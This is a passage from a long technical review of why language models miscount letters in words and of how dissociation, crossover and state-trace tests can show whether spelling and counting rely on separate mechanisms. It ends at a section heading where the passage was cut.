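In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 2 to 9 billion parameters to say immediately how often a letter occurred in a word. The correct answers were split equally between one, two and three. The models' accuracy was close to 33%, the level expected from guessing. Most of the Qwen and Gemma models gave the same answer almost every time, usually one, whereas the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

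Yet probes could recover the correct count from the activity at the word's last token. The probes were more than 80% accurate in most layers, even on words absent from their training data. In the Qwen model that Datta and colleagues examined most closely, accuracy dropped below 80% at the end of the question, where the answer has to appear. The researchers tracked the probability of each answer from layer to layer and found that the last two layers shifted probability away from the correct answer. They conclude that models often compute the correct count and then suppress it.

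The evidence supports a weaker conclusion. A probe that learns from thousands of labelled words may learn to combine scattered information about letters into a count, even if the model never does. The tracking result is also inconclusive because it covers only questions that the models got wrong, and on those the wrong answer must overtake the right one at some layer. If a model outputs 1 by default, the layer that adds the default 1 will appear to suppress the right answer, whether or not the model had computed it.

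A count can be readable from a model's activity at a position where the model makes little use of it. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) studied a related task, in which models counted identical items, such as a row of a's separated by commas. In six open models, a probe could read the running count from the activity at the end of the prompt, but changing the count there almost never changed the answer. Changing it at the positions of the items themselves, halfway through the network, did alter the answer in three of the models, so those models made some use of the count there.

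### Counting things that are not letters

If counting is the weak step, models should also miscount items that are not hidden inside tokens, and small models do. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) gave five models a list of ten *apple*s, each a single token. Two models answered correctly, two answered 8 and one answered 14. Hidden letters cannot explain these mistakes, since the models only had to count whole tokens.

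Adding commas between the words fixed the errors in two of the three failing models, so even this simple test measures more than the ability to count. Venkatesh traced the errors to feed-forward layers near the output, and disabling the main one changed the wrong answer. Probes could recover the right count throughout these models, but each extra *apple* also made the prompt one token longer, so the probes may have been detecting prompt length.

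Larger models can count far more items than a word has letters. Dai and Fan measured how many identical items 205 models could count before their answers were usually wrong. The median was 50, Claude Fable 5 reached 317, and the best result was 627. The results span two orders of magnitude, which implies that the weakest models lose count within the length of an ordinary word. But a model that can count 50 a's should be able to count three r's easily once it has found them.

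Weak counting therefore plausibly contributes to the errors of models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, but it is a poor explanation for those of most large models. The comparison is imperfect because the model counts every item in a row of a's, whereas in *strawberry* it has to separate the r's from seven other letters. A list of ten words in which one occurs three times would be a closer match.

### Do errors follow the tokens?

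Uzan and Pinter (2026), in *CHARBENCH*, looked for traces of tokenization in the errors themselves. They drew on 175,000 strings of four to ten characters and tested seven models from 2024 or earlier, with an instruction to reply with a number and nothing else. This prevented the models from spelling the word out first. The models averaged 50.3%, but the tasks differed widely:

| Task | Average accuracy |
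|---|---|
| Count how often a letter occurs | 77.3% |
| Count the different letters in the word | 48.0% |
| Give the position of a letter's first occurrence | 43.6% |
| Give the position of its last occurrence | 32.4% |

Counting how often a letter appears, which made these failures famous, was the easiest of the four tasks. Finding a letter's position was much harder, which agrees with the probing results. An embedding can hold a fair amount of information about which letters a token contains, but much less about where they are.

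Errors in counting a letter had little to do with how many tokens the word was split into. The number of tokens had an average correlation with accuracy of −0.05, compared with −0.21 for word length and −0.31 for the number of times the letter occurred. Tokens mattered more when models had to find a letter's position. In GPT-4o, the best model, the length of the token containing the letter predicted errors better than anything else Uzan and Pinter measured, with correlations of about −0.25.

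Accuracy could fall as the number of occurrences rises because a model counts poorly, or because it doesn't count at all and usually answers 1. A model that did the latter would often be right, since most letters that appear in a short word appear only once. The models did tend to give numbers that were too low. Mistral-7B beat Llama-3.3-70B by 72% to 62% although it is a tenth of the size, and its accuracy had the strongest link of all with the number of occurrences, at −0.53. A habit of answering 1 in the smaller model would explain both facts. Its answers for words with two or three occurrences would show whether it had this habit.

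The weak correlations with tokens also don't rule out tokenization as a cause. Uzan and Pinter compared words that were split into tokens in different ways, but none of their models took single letters as input. Reading tokens could make letter counting about equally hard for every word.

A second benchmark, *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026), gives more direct evidence about the role of tokens. It tested eight open models of 2 to 32 billion parameters on English words and on random strings of the same lengths. Tokenizers break the random strings into smaller pieces, with an average of 1.9 letters per token compared with 3.2 for the words. Of 197 comparisons, 25 showed a clear difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those, whereas a model that depended on familiarity should do better on words. Because the lengths match, this is good evidence that tokens with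 many letters make such tasks harder.

In their other main result, models had to give the length of an English word without reasoning first, and accuracy fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more. Larni and colleagues attribute the decline to letters hidden inside tokens, but the result is hard to interpret because words with more tokens are also longer. Letters are most completely hidden in one-token words, such as *getter* and *terminal*, yet the models got 43 of those 44 right. They may have learned the lengths of common words. Mistakes on longer words were often small. For example, Gemma 4 31B gave 11 as the length of *undeclared*, which has ten letters and is split into the tokens *unde*, *cl* and *ared*.

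Models that reasoned before answering still got 75% of the longest words right. The *unretrieved letters* explanation predicts this, since a model that reasons can spell the word out before it counts. But some of the eight models ran only with reasoning and others only without it, so part of the gap may come from differences between the models themselves.

The cleanest test would split the same word into tokens in two ways, which neither benchmark does. Typing spaces between the letters comes close, but earlier studies that inserted characters in this way reached conflicting conclusions about tokenization. Uzan and Pinter object that the extra characters make the input longer and unlike the text models train on. The choice of separator also matters, since one leading model in Dai and Fan's study could count 89 a's separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§). A test with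 only one separator may therefore measure that separator's effect instead of the effect of making the letters visible.

### Adding spelling to the input

Rabe and colleagues changed the input itself. In their *spelling bee embeddings*, half of what the model receives for each token is the usual learned embedding and half is built from the token's spelling:

embedding of a token = ½ × (usual embedding + spelling embedding)

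The model computes the spelling embedding from the first 16 bytes of the token, and an English letter takes one byte. Each possible byte has its own learned list of numbers. The model rotates each list by an amount that depends on the byte's position in the token, so that *on* and *no* get different embeddings, then adds the lists and scales the result.

They trained pairs of models, one with spelling and one without, on the same text in the same order. This makes the comparison much cleaner than one between models from different companies. In the largest pair, of about 0.9 billion parameters, the changes in accuracy were as follows:

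| Task | Usual embeddings | With spelling added |
|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | 12.6% | 27.4% |
| Name the letter at a given position | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Write a word backwards | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The model answered that *strawberry* has three r's when the input spelled out the word, and two when it didn't. Since only the input differed, poor access to letters was a cause of the miscounting. This is the best evidence for the tokenization account because it comes from an intervention rather than a correlation.

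That account doesn't explain all the errors in the same table, because the model still got nearly three-quarters of the counting questions wrong when every letter was supplied. Some of the remaining errors may come from the format, since the model receives the letters of a token added together and has to separate them. Others probably come from weak counting or too little practice, both likely in such a small model. Both models failed completely at writing words backwards and usually wrote them forwards instead. This suggests that they have a well-practised routine for spelling forwards, like reciting the alphabet, that they cannot easily adapt to other tasks.

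In a control, however, Rabe and colleagues gave each token the spelling of some other token. The model still predicted text better than the one with ordinary embeddings, though not as well as with correct spellings, so part of the general benefit does not come from correct spelling. They report this control only for text prediction. Testing the same model on counting would show whether correct spelling accounts for all of the gain there.

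Models that read characters or bytes directly would provide another test. Larni and colleagues cite two early examples, ByT5 and CANINE, as more robust on character-level tasks. Both models also differ from ordinary models in design and training, so a better score wouldn't isolate the effect of tokens as well as the comparison between the paired models does.

### Practice, and the models of 2026

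By November 2025 the leading models answered the strawberry question correctly, but Rabe and colleagues needed only a few attempts to find variants that the models got wrong. Versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini made mistakes on misspelled or invented words. Gemini failed when *strawberry* had an extra r and a parenthesis. In January 2026 Rabe and colleagues recorded further exchanges that they regard as evidence that developers had trained recent models on the question itself. Because the examples were selected, they show that the errors occurred but not how common they were.

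Misspelling *strawberry* with a fourth r exposes a memorised answer, because *three* is then wrong. The *too little practice* explanation predicts that training on some words should improve counting in others. A researcher could test this by training a model on letter questions about half the vocabulary and examining it on the other half. The explanation depends on how rare the questions are in the training data, rather than how rare the words are. Rabe and colleagues cite work by Fu and colleagues suggesting that a word's frequency in the training data has little to do with spelling errors.

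In October 2026 results from Larni and colleagues, mid-sized open models correctly answered most simple questions about short strings. Given four examples, the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 gave the correct length for 69.8% of strings, the 9-billion version for 88.0% and the 27-billion version for 95.8%. DeepSeek-R1-32B was right 99.4% of the time about whether a string contained a given letter. The results don't cover closed models or models above 32 billion parameters, which are likely to perform better. Any model that can run code can also answer these questions with a one-line program.

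The open models still fail at harder tasks. Larni and colleagues asked them to copy the text between two numbered character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words, and the best score was 6.75%. A person would find this tedious too, so it is less clearly a selective failure than miscounting the letters in a word.

The simple error still occurs in some products. In September 2026 a video showed ChatGPT's voice mode saying that *seventeen* has three e's. It spelled the word aloud correctly, with all four, but still said three. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, reports an OpenAI employee's explanation that voice mode was running an older model, GPT-Live-1, and had not passed the question to a stronger one. The error seems to count against *unretrieved letters*, since the letters were in the conversation. But the model had answered before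 it spelled the word, and it may have repeated that answer instead of counting again. Asking for the spelling first and the count afterwards would separate the two explanations.

### A problem of input or a missing part?

For the models that made the strawberry question famous, the evidence favours poor access to letters as the explanation. These models had incomplete information about the letters in a token, especially in long tokens and about the letters' positions, and they used it better when they could write the word out. Small models also counted poorly. Later training has removed much of the problem without changing how models read text.

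None of this requires a separate mechanism for spelling. If a patient cannot repeat spoken words, a clinician will check their hearing before suspecting a language disorder. Hearing loss can leave reading and writing untouched, so the patient's impairment may look highly selective even though the language system is intact. Similarly, when a model writes well but miscounts letters, its input suits the first task well and the second badly, and the same internal machinery could be handling both.

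The comparison works best with partial hearing loss, because models do recover many of the letters. That recovery happens inside the network and could in principle depend on parts that do nothing else, but research so far gives little sign of such parts. Hiraoka and Inui disabled the 100 neurons in Llama-3-8B that contributed most to each letter position, and spelling suffered most when they disabled those for the third letter onwards. But they measured only spelling, so the same neurons may matter just as much for other tasks. Datta and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another, and found no attention head that specialised in carrying information about letters. A mechanism could still be spread over many components, as Saha and colleagues found in their small networks.

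A stronger conclusion would need a failure that persists when the input is equally good for both tasks. Researchers could present the letters as separate tokens, try several separators, and check that the model can find a named letter in the list. If it can find the r's but not count them, yet can count repeated words of matched difficulty and rarity, hidden letters are no longer a good explanation.

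Evidence specifically for a spelling mechanism would have to come from inside the model. Researchers could look for components whose removal stops the model from spelling *berry* but not from defining it, translating it or counting how often it occurs in a list. Removing a different set of components should then disrupt the counting of both words and letters but leave spelling intact. It would also help to change the number of r's that the network appears to store for *berry* from two to three and see whether its answer for *strawberry* rises to four.

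## Testing whether a single mechanism could produce both patterns

Suppose researchers damage two copies of a model in different ways, and one copy now spells better than it counts while the other shows the reverse. Both patterns could come from damage to a single mechanism, slight in one copy and severe in the other. The result alone therefore would not establish that spelling and counting use separate mechanisms, and research on letter counting has not supplied evidence that they do.

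### How one resource can imitate two mechanisms

A resource is whatever a component supplies to the tasks that depend on it, such as the working neurons in one layer of a model. Following the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, Davies assumes that damage reduces the resource and that no task improves as the resource shrinks. One task may decline sooner or faster than another.

In this invented example, spelling and counting draw on the same resource. Spelling withstands mild damage and then collapses, whereas counting declines steadily.

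| Resource left | Spelling score | Counting score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (undamaged) | 95 | 71 |
| 0.7 | 90 | 60 |
| 0.3 | 20 | 45 |

The lightly damaged copy scores 30 points higher on spelling than on counting, while the heavily damaged copy scores 25 points higher on counting than on spelling, even though no part of the model serves only one of these tasks. The pattern is a resource artefact like the one Lashley suspected in his rats, except that here the difference occurs in both directions.

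This pair would not meet Teuber's definition, because the heavily damaged copy is well below normal at both tasks. However, the definition depends on where researchers draw the line between normal and impaired. If they treat a counting score of 60 or more as normal, and the lightly damaged copy scores 59 while a heavily damaged one scores 61, the pair meets the definition because of a two-point difference that may be luck.

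### The crossover test

Shallice's solution is to compare the two cases with each other on each task. Case A must do significantly better than case B on one task, and B must do significantly better than A on the other. No single resource that helps both tasks can produce such a crossover:

1. A spells better than B. Less of the resource never improves spelling, so A must have more of it than B.
2. Less of the resource never improves counting either, so A must count at least as well as B.
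3. But B counts better than A, which contradicts step 2.

The two copies in the table fail this test, since the lightly damaged one is better at both tasks. The memory patients HM and KF pass it, since HM had the better short-term memory and KF was better at learning new material.

Two shared resources can still produce a crossover. Davies describes a system with two modules that both tasks use, one task relying more on the first module and the other more on the second. For example, suppose that the scores are:

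spelling = 80 × M1 + 20 × M2

counting = 20 × M1 + 80 × M2

M1 and M2 are the strengths of the modules, and each is 1 in the undamaged system. Halving M1 gives scores of 60 for spelling and 90 for counting, and halving M2 gives the reverse. This is a clear crossover, even though neither task has a module of its own. A crossover therefore shows that the tasks need at least two things in different proportions, but not that either task has a separable mechanism.

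### Reversed association

The crossover test also relies on the resource helping both tasks, but some quantities help one task and harm another. A model that tends to answer 1, as Mistral-7B may have done, will do well on words that contain a letter once and badly on words that contain it twice. If two copies of the model differed only in the strength of this tendency, they would show a crossover, because the copy with the stronger tendency would do better on the first kind of word and worse on the second.

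Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, proposed a test of whether a single resource could explain the scores on two tasks. They assume that each score is monotonic, which means that it may go up or down as the resource grows but never changes direction. The two scores must then always move together, if the resource helps both tasks or harms both, or always move in opposite directions, if it helps one and harms the other. Researchers can rule out a single resource if the scores move together across some conditions and in opposite directions across others, a pattern Dunn and Kirsner call a reversed association.

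The two damaged copies in the table provide only one comparison, so they can't show a reversed association. Suppose that a third copy scores 50 on spelling and 70 on counting. In a state-trace plot, a method that the psychologist Donald Bamber introduced in 1979, each copy is a point with its spelling score on the horizontal axis and its counting score on the vertical axis. The three points are (20, 45), (50, 70) and (90, 60). As spelling improves, counting rises by 25 and then falls by 10. This reversed association rules out any explanation based on a single resource with a monotonic effect on each task.

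If we already know that the resource helps both tasks, a crossover between two copies is enough to rule out a single mechanism. The third copy counts better than the lightly damaged one (70 against 60) but spells worse (50 against 90). Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, confirm that a crossover suffices when every effect runs in the same direction.

They also correct Dunn and Kirsner's stronger claim that a reversed association shows the underlying processes to be independent. In their counterexample, one process contributes p to a task's score and another contributes −p², so the score is p − p². As p grows from 0 to 1, the score rises to 0.25 at p = 0.5 and then falls back to 0. If the score on a second task equals p, plotting the first score against the second gives a curve that rises and then falls. This is a reversed association, even though neither process can change without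 the other.

Performance can also be best at a middle level of a single quantity. *State trace analysis* (Ashby and Bamber, 2022) describes people sorting patterns that vary in stripe width and angle into categories. One task depends on width alone and the other on both features equally. In a well-known model of such tasks, people do better at the first task the more attention they pay to width, but they do best at the second when they divide their attention equally. Changing only the attention paid to width therefore produces a curve that rises and falls, much like the three points in the example.

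Ashby and Bamber conclude that monotonicity is a strong assumption and that state-trace analysis doesn't need it. Without it, though, researchers must show that no single curve of any shape fits the points. That requires many more conditions, because some curve will always fit three points.

### Running the test on a language model

A researcher can obtain many conditions from one language model, which is seldom possible with patients. The test has four steps:

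1. Choose two tasks and something that changes performance on both, such as the model's size, the stage of training, the amount of noise added to its activity or the share of neurons ablated.
2. Create at least two series of conditions. For example, ablate 10%, 20% and 30% of the neurons in an early layer, restore them, and then do the same in a late layer.
3. Measure both tasks in every condition and plot each condition as a point, marking which series it belongs to.
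4. Check whether one curve that only rises, or only falls, fits all the points.

The second series is essential because the points from a single series, which changes only one thing, will usually lie on one curve however many mechanisms the model has. If the early-layer and late-layer points lie on the same curve, both kinds of damage act as though they reduce a single resource. If they form two curves, a single resource can't explain both patterns.

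Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014) point out in *State-Trace Analysis* that the series must also cover overlapping ranges of scores. If spelling scores range from 70 to 90 in one series and from 10 to 30 in the other, nobody can tell whether the two would have formed a single curve. Conditions in which a score is at chance or close to 100% add little.

Sampling error can create false crossovers. The crossover in the example depends on the difference between scores of 70 and 60 in counting. If each copy answers its own sample of 100 questions, the standard error of that difference is 6.7 points, and two equally good copies would differ by at least 10 points about one time in seven. With 1,000 questions each, the standard error falls to 2.1 points, and a 10-point difference is very unlikely to arise by chance.

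More conditions also create more opportunities for a false crossover, since 20 conditions form 190 pairs. Testing all the conditions together is therefore better than picking out the most striking pair. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, used such a test, developed by Kalish and colleagues. It finds the set of scores that is closest to the observed scores while keeping the conditions in the same order on both tasks. It then simulates many experiments in which those scores are the true ones and counts how often sampling error alone produces a misfit as large as the one observed. If this seldom happens, the test rejects the single-resource explanation.

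### The closest results for language models

Nobody seems to have published a state-trace analysis of a language model under that name. The closest work is on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training. Much of this work measures performance by loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text.

*LLMs on the Line* (2025) compared models' loss on training or validation text with their performance on other tests. The choice of training data strongly affected the curve linking the two, while model size, context length and optimizer settings hardly affected it. Brandfonbrener, Anand and Vyas (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, also found simple curves relating one loss to another, even though some of their training sets were all code and others contained none. In state-trace terms, models that share training data lie on roughly one curve, and changing the data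 can move them to another.

Making a model larger or training it longer therefore acts much like increasing a single resource. This is weak evidence about mechanisms, because training could improve many separate mechanisms together, but it does show how easily a selective failure can arise without a separate mechanism. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that performance on some tasks stays at chance until a model's loss falls below a threshold. A model with a loss just above the threshold would fail those tasks but might do well on others. On a state-trace plot, the results for larger or longer-trained models would form a flat line followed by a climb, which a single resource can explain.

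*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also found that when performance on a task is plotted against loss, models with the same training data fall on a single, sometimes noisy, curve, whatever their size or length of training. But the curves are not always monotonic. If performance on one task improves and then worsens as loss falls, while performance on another improves throughout, plotting the two tasks against each other will show a reversed association even though only loss is varying. Before interpreting such a plot, researchers should check how performance on each task changes with loss.

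Comparisons between models from different developers also suggest that one quantity explains much of the variation in benchmark scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between 17 benchmarks. Benchmarks from different categories correlated almost as strongly (0.68) as those from the same category (0.79). Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports one large component in such scores and a second of borderline significance. Models that score high on the second component tend to do well on agentic tasks and poorly on vision and perhaps mathematics.

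*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), an earlier analysis, extracted three factors: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Standard factor analysis assumes that scores increase linearly with the underlying quantities, so a single quantity that affects some tasks nonlinearly can look like several factors. State-trace analysis is designed to avoid that mistake.

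### How many published dissociations survive

Psychologists often infer two processes from a dissociation, in which a change of conditions affects one task more than another. This inference depends on the assumption that equal changes in an underlying ability produce equal changes in scores. Stephens and colleagues object that they need not, particularly near the top or bottom of a scale.

One example from Stephens and colleagues is an experiment in which people judged whether arguments were logically valid. Under time pressure, their answers depended more on whether the conclusion was believable and less on whether it followed. The original researchers saw this as a sign of two kinds of thinking, one fast and intuitive and the other slow and deliberate. Stephens and colleagues plotted the answers given under time pressure against those given without it, with one point for each combination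 of validity and believability. The four points lay very close to one rising curve, so a single quantity, such as how strong each argument seemed, could explain both sets of answers.

They then re-examined evidence that prominent supporters of two-process theories had cited. In category learning, only 10 of 63 datasets gave significant evidence against a single underlying quantity. Thirteen of the 63 came from studies described as showing double dissociations, and only one of those 13 gave such evidence. In that experiment, the researchers told some participants that they and a partner would get a bonus only if both did well enough. The pressure made them worse at learning categories with a simple rule but better at learning categories that required combining several features.

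The count for reasoning is less certain because most of the original papers did not report how much individual scores varied. With scores on a scale from 0 to 1, 6 of 16 tests were significant when the missing standard deviations were assumed to be 0.10, but none were when they were assumed to be 0.20 or 0.30. Stephens and colleagues consider 0.10 optimistic, and the figures they cite from comparable experiments range from 0.15 to 0.25. The true number of significant tests is therefore probably well below six.

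A dataset that fails this test may still involve more than one resource. Some experiments had only four conditions, so the test had little chance of detecting more than one. But 63 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about three significant results by chance, so a few of the ten datasets that passed may be false positives.

Ashby and Bamber dispute the claim that the other dissociations "disappear". Nearly all of them were single dissociations, which can fit on a monotonic curve because such a curve can contain a flat stretch. Ashby helped to develop the two-system theory that much of this evidence was meant to support, but the objection is sound. The dissociations remain in the data, but they don't rule out a single underlying quantity, as researchers had thought they did.

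### Two curves from one small network

A plot with two curves is harder to interpret. Yeates and colleagues investigated this problem with a simple recurrent network, which feeds its previous internal state back in as input, and whose workings they knew completely. The network learned to predict sequences of two symbols, X and Y, that followed one of two hidden rules. The third symbol in each group of three matched the first under one rule, as in XYX, and differed from it under the other, as in XYY.

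Yeates and colleagues trained networks at two learning rates, 0.15 and 0.40. The learning rate controls how much a network's connections change after each error. The researchers measured learning at seven stages of training and plotted success with one rule against success with the other. The two learning rates produced two different curves, because faster learning helped more with the matching rule than with the other. The researchers had expected the faster networks to move further along the same curve.

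A simpler network, with one layer of adjustable connections and no feedback, behaved as expected. The points for both learning rates fell on one straight line, which explained 99.4% of the variation. In the recurrent network, the points for the two learning rates showed a reliable but modest separation. A straight line explained 94.6% of the variation, and taking the learning rate into account raised this to 98.1%.

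They conclude that state-trace analysis can detect processes at a much finer grain than most of its users had assumed, such as learning in two successive layers of one network. They argue that researchers should stop equating the number of curves with the number of systems. Even a single curve may come from several processes that a manipulation affects equally.

The result is less surprising given that the networks differed in both learning rate and amount of training. In the simpler network, both seem to have changed only how much it had learned, so they acted as one quantity, but in the recurrent network they had different effects. A transformer has many more layers in which two manipulations can have different effects. Two curves should therefore be common in language models, and finding them is weak evidence for separable mechanisms.

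### Parameters and systems

Ashby and Bamber argue more generally that a state-trace plot can show how many parameters, or underlying quantities, vary across the conditions, but not how many systems those parameters belong to. In their example, an experimenter changes the angle of a cannon's barrel, the amount of gunpowder and the weight of the ball, then records how high the ball rises, how long it flies and how far it goes. In a three-dimensional plot, the results lie on a surface, which means that two parameters are varying.

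We can't tell from the plot how many processes move the ball, because three different views fit the data. One person may see a single process that follows Newton's laws. Another may see two, one that sets the ball's speed and one that sets its direction. A third may also see two, but divide the flight into vertical motion, which gravity affects, and horizontal motion, which it does not.

To prove the point, Ashby and Bamber define a single system as one in which any parameter that affects one task also affects the other. With more than one system, some change can affect one task and leave the other alone. They then show that a single system can imitate almost any plot. Take the scores of any case and define two parameters:

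a = spelling + counting

b = spelling − counting

The lightly damaged copy scores 90 and 60, so a, the sum, is 150 and b, the difference, is 30. The original scores are (a + b)/2 and (a − b)/2. Changing either parameter alone changes both scores, so a model with these two parameters counts as a single system. It can reproduce any set of points, including a reversed association. Ashby and Bamber also prove the converse, that a model with several systems can reproduce any plot from a single system.

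The parameters a and b are just the scores renamed, so they don't explain how a model spells or counts. The proof shows that the plot alone isn't enough to tell whether one system or several produced the scores. Other evidence, such as which component a researcher disabled, can still make one explanation more plausible than the other.

The proof has one exception, which matters for ablation. If researchers disable more and more of a component and spelling declines while counting stays exactly the same, the points form a horizontal line. No single system, as Ashby and Bamber define it, can produce that line, but one would expect it from a separable mechanism for spelling. A simple dissociation can therefore reveal more about a model's parts than a reversed association.

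Ashby and Bamber warn that distinguishing a level line from a slightly sloped one takes a great deal of data. Even with 1,000 questions per condition, a two-point loss in counting accuracy would be within the sampling error. More questions reduce that uncertainty, but accuracy may also stay the same because the questions are too easy to reveal a loss or because other components compensate.

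## How far a double dissociation supports separate mechanisms

If damaging one component impairs spelling but not counting, and damaging another does the reverse, both components may still be tiny parts of a system that the two tasks otherwise share. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tested how misleading a double dissociation can be, mostly by damaging small artificial neural networks.

### Shared systems that look separate

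Even an extreme double dissociation is compatible with almost complete overlap between the mechanisms behind two tasks, because each task needs only one small part that the other doesn't use. Chater (2003) shows this with food allergies in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* One person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. The same system digests both foods and only some chemical details differ, but someone who knew nothing of anatomy might infer two separate systems from the allergies. Bullinaria and Chater (1993) had already argued in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* that long-term and short-term memory could share a very large array of modules and still dissociate, provided that each had one module to itself.

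The parts whose damage produces a double dissociation need not be specific to either task. Blisters from javelin practice can ruin an athlete's javelin throwing but largely spare their shot-putting, and blisters from the shot can do the reverse. Both events use the same hand but press on different parts of it. Davies's two shared modules work the same way, since both tasks use both modules but depend on them to different degrees.

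Chater also describes a case where both tasks normally depend equally on the damaged parts. People use their legs and right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. Someone who injures their right hand can no longer write, but can still pick fruit with the left. Someone who injures their legs can write from a chair, but can't reach the fruit. The double dissociation arises because each task has a backup for a different part.

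The same problem arises in language models because other components can compensate for disabled ones, as in the Mary-and-John task. An ablation therefore shows which components a model needs for a task, which may be fewer than it normally uses.

Even when a system consists of modules, a double dissociation may not reveal what they are. In *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, Chater and Ganis (1991) systematically damaged a simple electrical system and concluded that double dissociations typically fail to uncover a system's modular structure.

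Chater still thinks psychologists can learn from patients, because a single dissociation can be strong evidence against a theory that cannot reproduce it. For example, the patient WB could still read real words aloud but could no longer read non-words. This is a challenge for some models that use a single network to read aloud, whatever other patients can do.

### Plaut's reading network

The best-known simulation concerns concrete words, such as *table*, and abstract ones, such as *truth*. Bullinaria gives the scores of two patients whom it was meant to explain:

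| Patient | Abstract words read correctly | Concrete words read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| CAV | 55% | 36% |
| PW | 13% | 67% |

The patient CAV did better than the patient PW on abstract words and worse on concrete ones, so one shared resource that helps with both kinds of word can't explain their results. In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut showed that a network without separate systems for abstract and concrete words could produce both patterns, so the results don't establish that the brain has such systems.

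The network read 40 words by mapping spelling to meaning and then meaning to sound. It had 32 units for letters in particular positions, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds. Layers of 10 hidden units, which the designer did not assign any meaning, passed signals from each group to the next. Other layers of 10 "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning and sound units.

The network found the meaning of a word in two stages:

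1. Signals from the letters passed through the hidden units and activated a rough version of the word's meaning.
2. The meaning units and clean-up units passed signals back and forth until the pattern settled into the exact meaning.

Concrete words had more semantic features than abstract words, and their features tended to occur together. During training, the network therefore became better at completing the meanings of concrete words when the first stage's output was imperfect. Abstract words had fewer features for the clean-up stage to use, so they depended more on an accurate first stage.

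Plaut damaged the network at two sites, both of which took part in reading both concrete and abstract words. As Davies reports, removing 20% of the connections from the letters to the hidden units severely impaired abstract words but largely spared concrete ones. This damage made the rough meanings less accurate, and the clean-up stage could repair those of concrete words more easily. Removing 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units impaired concrete words more, because they relied more on clean-up.

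These were the main effects of damage at each site, but individual lesions were less predictable. *Double dissociations emerge in a "flat" attractor network* (Malharin and Magnuson, 2023) points out that random damage to either site could produce either deficit. The pattern of errors therefore did not reliably show where the damage was, let alone whether the network had separate parts for the two kinds of word.

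Malharin and Magnuson tried a simpler design, in which speech sounds activate meanings directly and the meaning units are connected to one another. They trained ten networks on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Damage between sound and meaning produced both kinds of deficit at every level of severity, reproducing Plaut's double dissociation. Damage among the meaning units impaired only concrete words, which they call partial modularity. With only 20 abstract words, each error on an abstract word lowers accuracy by five percentage points, so a deficit can more easily arise by chance.

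### When more units share the work

Bullinaria and Chater found double dissociations in an even smaller network. It had 8 inputs, 16 hidden units and 8 outputs, and its task was to copy a string of eight ones and zeros. If the string began with 0000 or 1111, it also had to flip the last three digits. This gave 224 ordinary strings and 32 special ones. Removing a single connection was enough to produce a dissociation in either direction:

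| Damage | Errors on ordinary strings | Errors on special strings |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Remove a different connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |
| Weaken all connections equally | 0.0% | 96.9% |

A network in which one connection matters this much isn't a good model of a brain. Bullinaria and Chater found that in larger networks the double dissociations were replaced by single ones, in which regular items survived damage better than irregular ones. Bullinaria attributes this to how a network learns, which is by adjusting its connections after each error. Regular items require similar adjustments, which add up, while irregular items require conflicting ones, which partly cancel. By the end of training, the signals for regular answers are usually further from the point at which an answer becomes wrong.

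Suppose an output unit gives the right answer only when its total signal is at least 2.2, and the signal is 8 for a regular item and 4 for an irregular one. In a large network, removing half the connections at random roughly halves both totals, to 4 and 2, so the unit still gets the regular item right but gets the irregular one wrong. More damage will eventually make it fail on both, but no amount will make it fail on the regular item first.

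The argument works only if each unit has a small influence. To check this, Bullinaria and Chater used a contribution ratio:

contribution ratio = signal from one unit ÷ total signal from all units

If three units contribute 5, −4 and 3, the total is 4, and the ratio of the first unit's contribution to the total is 1.25. Removing that unit changes the total to −1, which reverses the answer. If 100 units contribute 0.04 each, the total is again 4, but every ratio is 0.01, so removing one unit has little effect. Bullinaria trained networks with 30 and with 100 hidden units on the same task. Many ratios were well above 1 in the smaller network, but very few were in the larger one. Avoiding such artefacts can take tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units needed to learn the task.

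Language models are much larger than these networks, but they don't necessarily spread every task across many components. In one of the training runs that He and colleagues examined, a single attention head was enough to carry the answer. Researchers should measure how concentrated a task is before they rule out a small-network effect as the cause of a dissociation.

Large networks also pose the opposite problem, because random damage may not reveal modules that do exist. Bullinaria and Chater imagine a network with two modules of 100 units each and another 200 units that both tasks use. If a lesion removes 10 of the 400 units at random, it will spare a given module only about 5% of the time. If it removes 40, it will spare that module about five times in a million, so damage on that scale would almost never reveal the modules.

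Some distinct components can't be dissociated, even by damage confined to one of them. In *Functional independence and cognitive architecture*, Bergeron gives the example of Broca's area, a brain region that may put speech sounds in order, and a region of the temporal lobe that supplies them. Damage to the temporal region disrupts Broca's area's contribution to speech, but Broca's area could still put things in order if it received its input from elsewhere. In an artificial network, a researcher could test for this kind of independence by supplying the missing input directly.

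### A dispute partly about the word "module"

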